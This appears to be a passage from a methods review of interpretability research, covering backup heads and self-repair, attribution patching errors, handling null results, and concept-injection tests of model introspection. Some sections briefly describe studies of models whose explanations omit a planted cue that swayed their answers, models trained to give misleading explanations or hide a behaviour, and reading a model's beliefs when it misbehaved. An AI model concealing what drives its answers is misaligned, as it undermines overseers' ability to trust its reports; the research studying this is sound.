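Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads in 2022 and suspected that they were caused by dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a model. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found the same behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, which was trained without dropout. They ablated one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this recovery came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before. The rest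 came from late MLPs, which normally lower the leading token's logit and did so less after the ablation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this to single heads and ordinary text in several model families. They compared a head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with how much that logit fell when they ablated the head. If a head contributes 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the original contribution, so ablating a useful head improved the prediction.

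Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to LayerNorm, the rescaling step before the unembedding. LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the divisor shrinks and the remaining contributions to the logits grow. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ablation makes the divisor 2% smaller. The remaining 14.5 becomes about 14.8, so the measured loss is 0.2 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output.

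Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a compensated component usually remains visible, because 30% of a large effect is still fairly large. A small experiment could miss it, though. If the scatter stays the same, detecting 30% of an effect takes about 11 times as many items as detecting all of it.

### Finding the backups

Conditional co-ablation, the method that Gong and colleagues propose, starts from a set of components that the researcher already knows to be important. It scores every other component by

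(size of its ablation effect with the known set removed) − (size of its ablation effect with the known set present).

One way to measure the size of an intervention's effect is to compute the variance of the changes in all tokens' logits, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model. This score doesn't require knowing the right answer, and it isn't affected by changes that raise all logits equally.

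They prove that measurements on the intact model can't always replace this comparison. For example, a model might sum the outputs of two heads, a main head that outputs 1 and a second head that outputs 0. The second head may be a backup that outputs 1 only when the main head is missing, or it may be irrelevant and always output 0.

| Heads removed | Output if the second head is a backup | Output if it is irrelevant |
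|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Second head | 1 | 1 |
| Main head | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The cases are identical in the first two rows, so no amount of data on the intact model, or on ablating the second head alone, can distinguish them. Once the main head is ablated, ablating the second head as well lowers the output by 1 if it is a backup and changes nothing if it is irrelevant.

A researcher could also look for redundancy by ablating heads in groups, but GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 groups of three. For each prompt, co-ablation takes only two runs per candidate, plus two that all candidates share. It captures every interaction between the candidate and the known set, including those that involve several heads.

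With the three name movers as the known set, the score ranked the eight backups among the other 141 heads with a ROC-AUC of 0.941. The best score from the intact model reached 0.665. Scores measured only after removal reached at most 0.767, because they also pick out heads that were already important before it. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other groups of three heads that did similar damage, the ROC-AUC fell to about 0.40, slightly worse than chance.

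The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. In 12 tests on four kinds of mechanism, the score's rank correlation with repair was positive 11 times but averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads it selected completed a circuit better than random heads did, but they beat each model's next most obvious candidates in only five of the eight. The method also needs a known set to remove, which a researcher with only null results doesn't have.

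### Is it repair or existing opposition?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose*, from October 2026, argues that much of what looks like self-repair is opposition that was there before the ablation. Rushing and Nanda had described a simple case in which one component adds *x* to a logit, and a later component reads the first one's output and adds −0.7*x*. Ablating the first removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3*x*. This looks like repair of the other 0.7*x*, but the later component has only stopped subtracting it.

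To test this idea, the researchers varied a component's signal in steps instead of deleting it. They call the strength of the signal the dose, λ. It is 1 when the component has its normal activation, −1 when it has its activation from a prompt with the opposite answer, and 0 halfway between. They then fitted a line to the contribution of each later component:

contribution = constant + γλ.

If γ is negative, the later component contributes more as the signal weakens. In four models answering true-or-false questions, 68 of 81 later components had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of the slopes were negative.

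In GPT-2 small, the researchers varied name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and measured ten heads in later layers. Seven responded linearly, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had by far the largest compensating response in this test, with a slope of −0.89. It is a negative name mover, which normally suppresses the right answer, and it did so less when the signal weakened. The heads the paper lists as backups had slopes between −0.004 and −0.13.

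The two papers partly describe different heads. Co-ablation identifies components whose effect grows after a removal, so it would tend to miss a head whose opposition only shrinks. The backup heads don't fit either description exactly. As a group, they already added 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact model, so they were neither dormant nor opposing the correct name.

Researchers still dispute whether the backups respond in proportion to any weakening of the name movers or only once the weakening passes some threshold. An experiment could settle this by weakening all three name movers in many small steps and measuring all eight backups at each step. If the slope of the backups' response over the first tenth of the range predicts their response to full removal, the compensation is a fixed coupling that was present all along. If their response stays flat at first and then rises, the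 backups switch on at a threshold.

The existing data aren't enough to answer this question. The October experiment varied only two of the three name movers, could not affect the backups in layer 9, and used five doses within the normal range. In the true-or-false models, a curve predicted held-out doses better than a line did, though the curvature was small. Gong and colleagues found that the backups' response grew as they removed more name movers. This is evidence against a single all-or-nothing switch, but removing three heads one by one gives very few steps.

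What a weak ablation effect means depends on when the compensation happens. If a later component cancels 70% of a head's contribution in the intact model, the head's net effect on the output really is small. If a backup switches on only after the ablation, the head was producing the full effect in the intact model, and the ablation result understates it.

### OR-gates and the direction of patching

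Heimersheim and Nanda compare redundancy to a logic gate. In an OR-gate, either of two components is enough to produce the behaviour, while in an AND-gate the model needs both.

| Gate | Corrupt A in the clean run | Restore A in the corrupted run | Corrupt A and B in the clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | No change, because B still works | Behaviour returns | Behaviour fails |
| AND | Behaviour fails | No change, because B is still corrupted | Behaviour fails |

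If two components form an OR-gate, corrupting them one at a time gives two null results, and a researcher may rule out both. Restoring either one in a run where both are corrupted reveals its effect. In an AND-gate, corrupting either component has an effect, but restoring only one does not.

Backup heads behave roughly like one input to an OR gate, but restoring activations from a clean run won't reveal a fully dormant backup, because the main head was working in that run and the backup contributed nothing. Restoring activations can therefore find the main head, but finding the backup requires removing the main head first.

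### Attribution patching

Exact activation patching needs a separate run for every component. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position, far too many to patch one by one. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward pass. The backward pass computes the gradient, which is how fast the score changes with each activation. The estimate is then

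effect ≈ gradient × (new activation − old activation).

This is a first-order approximation, which assumes that the score changes at a constant rate from the old activation to the new one. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two situations in which this assumption produces false negatives.

First-order estimates can miss a large effect when attention is saturated. If a head chooses between two tokens, its attention to one of them is 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*)), where *d* is that token's lead in attention score. At *d* = 8, the attention is 0.9997 and the slope is only about 0.0003. If a patch changes *d* from 8 to −8, attention to that token falls by 0.999, but the first-order estimate is a fall of 16 × 0.0003, or about 0.005.

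The other is cancellation between paths. Suppose a component raises the score by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through a later layer, so its true effect is 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is 1.0 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true effect.

The improved method, AtP\*, has a correction for each problem. For attention, it recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. For cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. In the example, blocking the layer that carries the −0.99 gives an estimate of 1.0, so the method no longer misses the component. In tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, the attention correction helped considerably. The cancellation correction helped less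 when estimates were averaged over many prompts, because the paths seldom cancel on all of them.

Kramár and colleagues also describe a check for remaining misses. The researcher patches the top-ranked components exactly, then patches random subsets of the others. Comparing the subsets that contain a given component with those that don't gives an upper limit on its effect. The calculation assumes that effects roughly add up, which is false for an OR-gate. AtP\* aims only to match exact patching, so it can also miss any component that exact patching misses because of self-repair.

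### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that most of the error comes from the way the rest of the network responds to the patch, not from the curvature at the patched component. They therefore add the next term of the approximation:

effect ≈ *g*·δ + ½ δᵀ*H*δ,

where δ is the change in the activation, *g* is the gradient, and *H*, the Hessian, describes how the gradient itself changes. The extra term takes one more backward pass. Its size relative to the first term gives a reliability score, and a value above about 0.3 means that the first-order estimate needs checking.

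In the attention example, the second term is about −0.043, eight times the first, so the reliability score flags the estimate. But the corrected estimate is still only −0.048, because the curve's slope and curvature are both small at the starting point. For large changes, Zhang and Wang divide the patch into smaller steps and apply the correction at each. With five steps, the estimate becomes −0.95, close to the true −0.999.

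They measured the average error on the five components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

| Model and task | First-order | Corrected in one step | Corrected in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

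The correction worked well in the first two rows, but in Pythia-410M a single step overshot and increased the error. On factual prompts in Gemma, even five steps left an error of about 41%, which is too large to rule out a component from the estimate alone.

For example, head 4.11 in GPT-2 small, which helps detect the repeated name, had the seventh-largest effect by exact patching, but attribution patching underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. A researcher who followed up only the top 20 would have missed it. Its reliability score was 1.32, so the check would have caught the problem, and the correction moved the head up to 12th.

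The reliability score is better for deciding what to recheck than for ruling out a component. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but the other 11% passed as reliable. Only 36% of the flagged estimates were that wrong.

### When the score favours the worse circuit

Automated searches often use a faithfulness score to decide which components belong to a circuit. They replace the signals from everything outside the proposed circuit and measure how closely the output still matches the full model's. If removing a component doesn't lower the score, the search drops it. The unchanged score is another null result, and relying on it assumes that the score ranks circuits correctly.

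In October 2026, Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a faithfulness score identifies the better of two equal-sized circuits in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* They counted a circuit as better if it gave the full model's answer (for one task, a correct answer) on more unseen prompts. They took circuits found by four automated search methods on four tasks in pretrained language models, and replaced signals from outside each circuit with activations from other prompts. The faithfulness score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method.

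Their explanation is that the test replaces signals that the parts it keeps normally receive from the rest of the model, so a circuit may score well because it tolerates the replacements. To check this, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs that the score had ranked wrongly and restored some of the original outside signals. This reversed the ranking in 96 pairs, and in 60 of them restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair, which makes it easier to find one that works by luck, but they counted only those that also worked on new prompts.

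Part of the disagreement may instead arise because the faithfulness score compares whole probability distributions, while the measure of the better circuit depends mainly on the top answer. Two such measures will sometimes disagree in any surroundings. When the score ranked the worse circuit higher in this setting, the loss averaged only one or two percentage points. Losses were much larger with zero ablation. On one task, which requires the model to name a later year, the score misranked 53.4% of pairs of deliberately altered circuits, and the circuit it ranked higher was on average 25.5 points worse.

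### An order of checks

If the null result came from attribution patching, the researcher should start with exact patching, because the effect may appear there. In GPT-2 small, patching all 144 heads is easy. In a larger model, the researcher can patch the component in question, every component the reliability score flags, and a random sample of those with low estimates. If none of 60 sampled components has a large effect, then by the rule of three, at most about 5% of the low-estimate components do.

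The next check is to patch in both directions, which at most doubles the number of runs. An effect in only one direction suggests an OR-gate or an AND-gate, and corrupting the component together with its likely partners can show which gate it is.

Joint ablation comes third because it requires choosing what to remove. If part of the mechanism is known, the researcher can ablate that part and test the component again. If nothing is known, heads that attend to the same token are reasonable to group. The researcher should also ablate a few unrelated groups that do similar damage as controls, since a badly disturbed model may respond differently to any further ablation. The researcher can instead ablate the component while freezing all later components at their normal outputs. This prevents them from compensating but shows only the component's direct contribution, so it would miss the S-inhibition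 heads, which work by changing where the name movers attend.

Finally, the researcher should repeat the test with more than one kind of ablation, because the same method can disturb two heads by different amounts. When the October researchers replaced the name movers' activations with their means, the replacement fell outside the range between the two opposite prompts for 40% of prompt pairs in head 9.6, but for only 8% in head 9.9. Mean ablation and swapping in activations from other prompts are a sensible pair. Zero ablation is riskier because it can change the LayerNorm divisor a lot. In one Pythia-160M head, Rushing and Nanda found that zero ablation could raise the right token's logit even where the head had been contributing to it. If the zero-ablation result differs from the other two, the researcher should repeat the zero ablation with the divisor frozen at its normal value.

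## Searching further without producing a false positive, and when to accept the null

A researcher with a null result can change the prompt, score, dataset, labels, token position or intervention and try again. Each change may reveal a mechanism the first measurement missed, but it also adds another chance of a false positive. If there is nothing to find, twenty independent tries at a 5% error rate have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive, the same as for the twenty groups in the earlier example.

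Twenty tries are easy to reach because, as *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out, the choices multiply. Three prompts, three scores and four layers make 36 analyses, which would have an 84% chance of producing at least one false positive if they were independent. Analyses of the same data usually overlap, so the real chance is lower, but it can still be far above 5%.

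### Rechecking only the nulls

People tend to look for errors when a result disappoints them and stop when it pleases them, as Einstein and de Haas did when their measurement agreed with their theory. Suppose a researcher looks for 100 mechanisms with instruments that detect 80% of real ones and give false positives 5% of the time. The researcher accepts every positive result but retries every null up to three times, each time with a new, independent instrument.

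| Mechanisms that exist | Positive results after one try | Positive results after up to four tries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 40 true, 2.5 false | 49.9 true, 9.3 false |
| 10 of 100 | 8 true, 4.5 false | 10.0 true, 16.7 false |

Retrying recovers nearly all the missed mechanisms, but it also produces more false positives. If half of the mechanisms tested exist, the share of positive results that are false rises from 6% to 16%, which may be acceptable. If only ten exist, the share rises from 36% to 63%, so most of the discoveries are wrong. A long search is easier to justify when there was good reason to expect the mechanism. In the case where ten exist, retesting each positive result once on new data would cut the false positives from 16.7 to about 0.8, but would also lose two of the ten true ones.

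### Promising results that did not last

In *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (Kendiukhov, 2026), an AI system proposed and tested 141 hypotheses about how scGPT and Geneformer, two models trained on gene activity, arrange genes in their activations. About 40 looked positive, and roughly 27 of these passed their first control. Fewer than 15 passed a strict control, which required a result to beat the strongest of several chance baselines.

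The number of tests explains only part of this, since 141 tests of effects that don't exist would give about seven false positives at a 5% error rate. Often the problem was a weak control. For example, scGPT seemed to arrange genes in loops, and the loops were significant in at least 11 of 12 layers in every tissue when compared with shuffled data. But none of the 24 tests was significant when the comparison was with networks that kept each gene's number of neighbours and changed which genes those neighbours were.

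Large effects were no more reliable. At least 15 hypotheses had large effects that disappeared under strict controls. Kendiukhov also tried to improve the best finding by adding more biological information. This raised its gain in AUROC from 0.094 to 0.134, but it went from beating the controls in every test to beating them in none.

A strict control can cause false negatives. Most results that survived came from immune tissue, and Kendiukhov notes that the databases used to check the hypotheses cover immune genes better than lung genes. Some failures in lung tissue may therefore be due to missing labels.

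Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) had similar trouble with promising results in *Pando*. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions using hidden rules, then tested whether interpretability tools helped an AI agent predict a model's decisions after seeing ten examples. More than once, one of the researchers tuned the prompts until a tool seemed to work, but had been paying attention only to the favourable part of the output, or the improvement was not statistically significant.

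An AI agent also searched for a better method, trying 78 variants in about 25 hours, using only models that made decisions about buying cars. The final variant beat the best existing method by 2.0 percentage points on those models, 1.4 on models that made other decisions, and 0.8 on models trained to give misleading explanations. These differences are all within the margin of error, but the gain would be expected to shrink like this if the search had partly overfitted to the car-buying models.

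### Rules for a further search

The researcher should list the planned changes and the reason for each before running anything else, and stop once all of them have been tried. A good reason is evidence of a fault that doesn't depend on the null result, such as a failed positive control or a corrupted prompt that barely lowered the score. "Another layer might work better" is a weak reason, because it applies to every layer and so sets no limit on the search.

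The list should also define success. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, fixed the data split, layers, method and six predictions for each model before computing any result on the held-out data. Each prediction was tested once against a numerical threshold, and the paper reports the misses. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) adds the verdict "unscoreable" for predictions whose instrument failed its own validity check. That verdict is especially useful for null results because it prevents a broken measurement from counting as evidence of absence.

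The next rule is to develop the measurement on one part of the data and test it once on another. If the test fails, the researcher can't adjust the measurement and test it again on the same data, because that data has become part of the search. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), a study of small models that repair their own code, used a strict version of this rule. The researchers could put an unplanned finding forward for one new test on fresh outputs, and if it failed, they could not put it forward again.

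Without new data, the researcher has to correct for the number of tries, including abandoned ones. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tries. Two unplanned comparisons in the code-repair study had p-values of 0.0025 and 0.0020. There were ten possible comparisons, so the corrected values were 0.025 and 0.020. Both were still below 0.05, but the researchers treated the findings only as leads.

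Correcting for the number of tries makes false negatives more likely. With twenty tries, each p-value has to be below 0.0025, which makes the minimum detectable effect 38% larger. Keeping the same sensitivity takes 1.9 times as many items, so a short list of well-motivated changes is better than a long one. If the tries overlap heavily, the researcher can instead repeat the whole search on many copies of the data with shuffled labels and record the best result from each. The real result is convincing only if fewer than 5% of the shuffled searches do as well.

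Researchers should also apply any new check to earlier positive results. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) did this for distributed alignment search (DAS), a form of activation patching that learns which part of an activation to replace. DAS often changes the output more than replacing the whole activation does. On one benchmark, its median score was two to three times as high, and people had taken such scores as evidence that DAS isolates a concept more cleanly.

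Tanyel and Ayvaz proved that when an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of replacing each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of replacing the whole. If replacing the learned part has three times the effect of replacing the whole, replacing the rest must push the output back by about twice the effect of replacing the whole. The usual DAS training objective rewards larger effects, so it favors parts like this. When they changed only the objective, most of the excess effect disappeared.

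Distributed alignment search (DAS) found effects at places where replacing the whole activation had no significant effect. Two real signals may be cancelling there, but training for a large effect can produce the same result. A positive result from DAS therefore does not by itself overturn a null result from ordinary patching.

### A direction fitted to scrambled labels

In 2009, neuroscientists scanned the brain of a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. Without correcting for the number of comparisons, they found activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) got a similar result in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, where a probe predicted the sentiment of film reviews from a language model with random weights. Comparing a trained model with a random one catches such errors, but they call this comparison a very low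 bar.

In September 2026, Eftekharizadeh proposed a higher standard in *What Would Falsify It?*, which studied whether models' explanations depend on a cue in the prompt. Each multiple-choice question began with the cue "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always wrong. The three main models chose the named answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often with the cue, but their explanations mentioned the cue at most 6.4% of the time.

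The standard pairs each kind of evidence with a control that is as similar as possible but carries no information about which option the cue named.

| Evidence that the explanation uses the cue | Other possible cause | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few components account for most of the cue's effect | They matter for any text | Random components of the same kinds in the same layers | The top components had 1.85 times the control's effect, below the required 2 |
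| Copying activations from the answer run changes the explanation | Any foreign activation would change it | Activations from a run with a different cue | No detectable difference |
| Erasing a direction that encodes the cue changes the explanation | The fitting method finds influential directions whatever the labels | A direction fitted to scrambled labels | The control had 61–76% of the effect in Llama-3.2-3B |

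To find the cue direction, Eftekharizadeh ran each question with two different cues and subtracted the activations, which cancels whatever depends only on the question. Eftekharizadeh then fitted a vector for each option so that the difference between two vectors predicted the change in activations. On new questions in Llama-3.2-3B, these predictions had an *R*² of 0.95. Erasing the predicted direction had the small effect described earlier, 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue itself.

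A random direction with typical geometry had a smaller effect of the opposite sign, so that control alone would have made the cue direction look specific. For the stricter control, Eftekharizadeh scrambled the option labels separately for each question and refitted the vectors. Erasing the resulting directions removed about as much from the activations as erasing the cue direction did, and it reproduced most of the effect. The cue direction therefore failed the standard, which required the upper confidence limit on the control's share of the effect to be below 50%.

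This control may be too strict. Although the labels are scrambled, the resulting vectors are still combinations of the same differences between activations, and nearly all the variation in those differences comes from which options the cues named. Erasing a scrambled direction therefore probably removes some information about the cue. The result shows that the effect was not specific to the fitted direction, but some of the 61–76% may still come from the cue.

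The study also shows why the final test needs separate data. Eftekharizadeh used 202 questions to develop the method, 298 to settle the remaining choices, and 1,616 as the pool for the final test. In a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, erasing the cue direction had a significant effect on the 298 questions, equal to 0.18% of the effect of changing the cue (95% confidence interval 0.03% to 0.35%). On the test set, the estimate was −0.06% and the interval included zero.

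Another intervention on that model did pass. It replaced the cue's component along the direction with the value from a run with the other cue, rather than erasing it. But this changed the activations about three times as much as the scrambled control did and twelve times as much as the random one, which could explain the larger effect. Eftekharizadeh reported the pass along with this problem and did not change the standard afterwards.

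### Can a null ever count?

Under the standard, a positive result must pass its control before it supports the claim that the explanation uses the cue. A failed test supports only the conclusion that this claim is "not established", because the model might use the cue through another direction, a nonlinear encoding or untested components.

This is reasonable for the cue experiment. The edit changed one direction at one token, and the cue was still in the prompt, so the model could still have used it when writing the explanation. Even if the model relied heavily on the cue, the edit might have had almost no effect.

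This rule needs a limit, because there is always another direction, layer or nonlinear encoding to try. Without a limit, someone who believes in a mechanism could answer every null result with "not established". By Sober's argument, a null result counts at least slightly against the mechanism if the instrument had any ability to detect it, and heavily if the instrument was sensitive.

Researchers should report a null result as "not established" when the instrument's sensitivity to the expected effect is unknown or low. When the sensitivity is high, they should say which effects the result excludes. It helps to decide in advance what would count as a convincing null, because after a disappointing result it is easy to imagine another route the mechanism could have taken.

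### Criteria for acceptance

A null result is reasonable to accept when the instrument passed its controls, the result rules out an effect as large as the one expected, and independent methods agree. The controls should include a known effect of about the expected size.

The second criterion requires an expectation that specifies the size of the effect. No experiment can exclude the claim that a head "contributes to the answer", because any effect above zero is compatible with it. If the claim is instead that the head provides at least a quarter of the logit difference, a 95% confidence interval of −3% to 5% would exclude it, provided that other components did not compensate.

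A researcher who did not choose a margin in advance can still report the narrowest one the data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this because it has more than 11,000 paired trials, enough to make even a trivial effect statistically significant. Readers can then compare the margin with their own expectations. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) adds that such a margin excludes larger effects but does not establish equivalence. If the margin is wider than the smallest effect that would matter, the result is inconclusive.

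An equivalence test also depends on counting independent items correctly. Before one test, Nadaf set an equivalence margin of 0.4 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval, −0.334 to 0.139, fell inside it, and the minimum detectable effect, 0.335, was below it. But the 195 test items came from 75 prompts. If items from the same prompt were perfectly correlated, the minimum detectable effect would be about 0.54, above the margin. Nadaf therefore limits the conclusion to the individual items.

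Independent methods matter because repeated nulls can all have the same cause. Two probes trained on the same wrong labels will fail together, but a probe and an ablation share fewer faults. In the earlier Bayesian example, the mechanism had a prior probability of 0.9. Nulls from two independent instruments, each with a 50% chance of working, lowered that probability to 0.71. If each instrument had a 95% chance of working, the same two nulls would lower it to about 0.08.

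A researcher who accepts a null result stops searching and reports what the result excludes. They can reopen the question if they find a specific new reason, such as a fault in one of the controls.

### Three tools that did not beat the transcript

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, is a good test of these criteria. It examined whether tools that read activations help explain a model's behaviour. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a function with parameters called "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 answers. Renaming the parameters "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30, so the names had caused the mistake.

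One study used 1,294 claims that a particular edit to a prompt would change Gemma's behaviour, about half of which were true. An AI agent read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true, either with no other help or with one of three tools. One tool was a sparse autoencoder, and the other two were models trained to answer questions about activations or describe them in words. With the transcript alone, the agent's AUROC was about 0.81.

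Karvonen and colleagues varied how often the agent could use each tool and how many tokens it could inspect, but none of the tools helped. The change in AUROC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero. They also tried agents from three companies, a second target model, a target model that reasons before answering, and an overnight automated search for better prompts and settings. A search like this is more likely to produce a false positive than a false negative, so finding no improvement makes the null more convincing.

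The sample was large enough to detect a useful improvement. By a standard formula, it had about an 80% chance of detecting an AUROC gain of 0.05, even assuming the agent's errors with and without a tool were unrelated. Since the agent judged the same claims in both cases, the true chance was probably higher.

The evidence from controls is weaker. The tools' outputs reversed the agent's answer on 8–16% of the claims, so the agent did use them. Similar tools had worked in earlier tests on models trained to hide a particular behaviour. But nobody knows how much a perfect reading of the activations would improve the agent's score on these claims. One useful control would be to give the agent invented tool outputs that state the right cause and check that its score rises.

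Karvonen and colleagues investigated why the tools failed. One tool describes activations in words, and its descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. They contained weaker hints for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Adding these hints to the prediction from the transcript raised the AUROC by only 0.001, so the hints mostly duplicated what the agent could already read.

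*Pando* gives partly independent support. Zhong and colleagues used different models and a different task, and also found no reliable benefit from sparse autoencoders, the logit lens or a circuit-tracing tool. Methods that use gradients to measure each input's influence did improve accuracy, by 3 to 5 percentage points. This result is something like a positive control, because it shows that the benchmark could detect useful information from inside a model when a tool provided it.

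Together, these results justify accepting a limited null: for ordinary behaviours like these, giving an agent one of the three tools as well as the transcript does not noticeably improve its predictions of what a prompt edit will do. They don't show that the activations lack information about causes, since a better tool might extract it. They also don't cover activation patching and other interventions, which the study excluded because they come close to running the experiment whose result the agent is supposed to predict.

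Anthropic also uses such tools to judge what a model believed when it misbehaved. In their summary of the work, Karvonen and colleagues note that such misbehaviour is often more sophisticated than the behaviours in the study, and might be easier to recognise in the activations. But a claim such as "the model thought this was allowed" usually reassures people because it implies that the model would have acted differently had it believed otherwise. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating such causal claims as only suggestive, and testing them where possible by changing the prompt or the activations.

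## A worked case: can a model detect a concept injected into its activations?

If a model could report on its own activations, a researcher could ask it directly instead of using tools like those Karvonen and colleagues tested. Several groups have tested this ability with concept injection, in which they add a vector representing a concept, such as bread, to the model's activations and ask whether it notices anything. Results for the same model include both zero detections in 400 trials and a detection rate above 30%.

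### The original finding

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports an experiment that Anthropic first published in October 2025. To make a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before its reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it, added the vector at one layer, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

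A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. The last condition matters because a model that has just written about bread for no reason could infer from its own text that something was wrong.

At the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never reported one, which puts their false positive rate below about 3%. But success depended heavily on the injection strength and the prompt. Opus 4.1 usually detected nothing at low strengths and became incoherent at high ones. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining injection, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the concept.

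### Zero detections in 400 trials

In 2026, an independent researcher repeated the test on Llama 3.1 405B to see whether large models from other companies could do the same. The researcher injected two concepts, love and capital letters, at layer 84 of 126, using five strengths and two versions of the prompt, and ran 20 trials of each combination. None of the 400 trials met all four conditions, and there were no false positives in 80 trials without an injection. The researcher also found nothing in further runs at layers 70, 90 and 100, and tentatively concluded that the ability comes from the way Anthropic trains its models.

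If the 400 trials were independent, the rule of three would put the success rate below 0.75%. But they covered only two concepts, and Lindsey had found that Opus 4.1 missed some concepts at injection strengths where it detected others. Suppose a model always detects a fifth of concepts and never detects the rest. Its overall success rate is 20%, but two concepts chosen at random would both be undetectable 64% of the time, however many trials the researcher ran on each.

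The experiment also had no positive control for detection, such as running the same code on a model known to report injections. It did have a partial check, because at high strengths Llama wrote strings of "caps caps caps", which showed that the vectors affected the output. At lower strengths the text made sense but the concept did not appear. The null result could have come from the layer, the choice of concepts, the researcher's compressed copy of the model, or a score that required the model to both detect the injection and name the concept. These were better reasons to doubt the null result than the expectation that the model would detect injections, which rested mainly on one finding in another company's models.

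Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested the same model with 821 concepts at eight layers. In 50 trials without an injection, the model never reported one. When a concept was injected, the model reported an injection in 4.3% to 31.7% of coherent answers, depending on the layer. The rate was highest at layer 30 and lowest at layer 70. The 400-trial experiment included layer 70 but not layer 30.

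The model named the right concept less often, in 12.9% of cases at layer 30 and 0.7% at layer 80. With a true success rate of 0.7%, 400 independent trials would all fail about 6% of the time, and testing only two concepts makes a complete failure more likely. The null result therefore rules out a success rate near 20% for love and capital letters at layer 84. It does not show that Llama cannot detect injections, or that detection requires Anthropic's training.

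### A signal too small to sample

These experiments all scored sampled text. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) instead read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model with 64 layers. They also changed the timing of the injection. They injected a concept vector into layers 21 to 42 while the model processed an opening message and a fixed, empty reply, then removed the vector and asked in a second message whether the model detected an injected thought. A model stores results for each token it processes, and its attention heads use these results when it processes later tokens.

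By this point, the only trace of the concept was in the stored results. The visible text was the same with and without the injection, so the model couldn't detect the injection from its own words. The researchers started the model's answer with "The answer is" and measured the probability that "yes" came next, averaged over nine concepts.

When asked plainly whether a concept had been injected, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without. A researcher sampling answers would need about 39,000 per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. With a few hundred, they would see almost only "no" answers. Reading the probabilities reveals the difference, but it could also arise if the injection made "yes" slightly more likely as an answer to any question.

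Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then added a document to the opening message. It explained how information from earlier tokens can reach later ones in a transformer and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" was now 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without, a difference that about 20 samples per condition would usually reveal. The longer message also gave the injection more tokens to act on, but filler text of the same length had only a minor effect with this question, so length was not the main cause.

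They used the logit lens to see where the signal arose. The probability of "yes" began to rise at around layer 48. The gap between runs with and without an injection was largest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability approached 100% with an injection. It then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. vgel's blog post about an earlier version of the experiment, *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, shows a smaller rise in these layers even without an injection, so a high probability there is not enough without a comparison to the uninjected run.

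Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen3-235B. When these models denied an injection that had happened, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times its value without an injection, then dropped in the late layers. Injection mostly left the ratio unchanged or lowered it on unrelated questions, so a general push towards "yes" does not explain the pattern.

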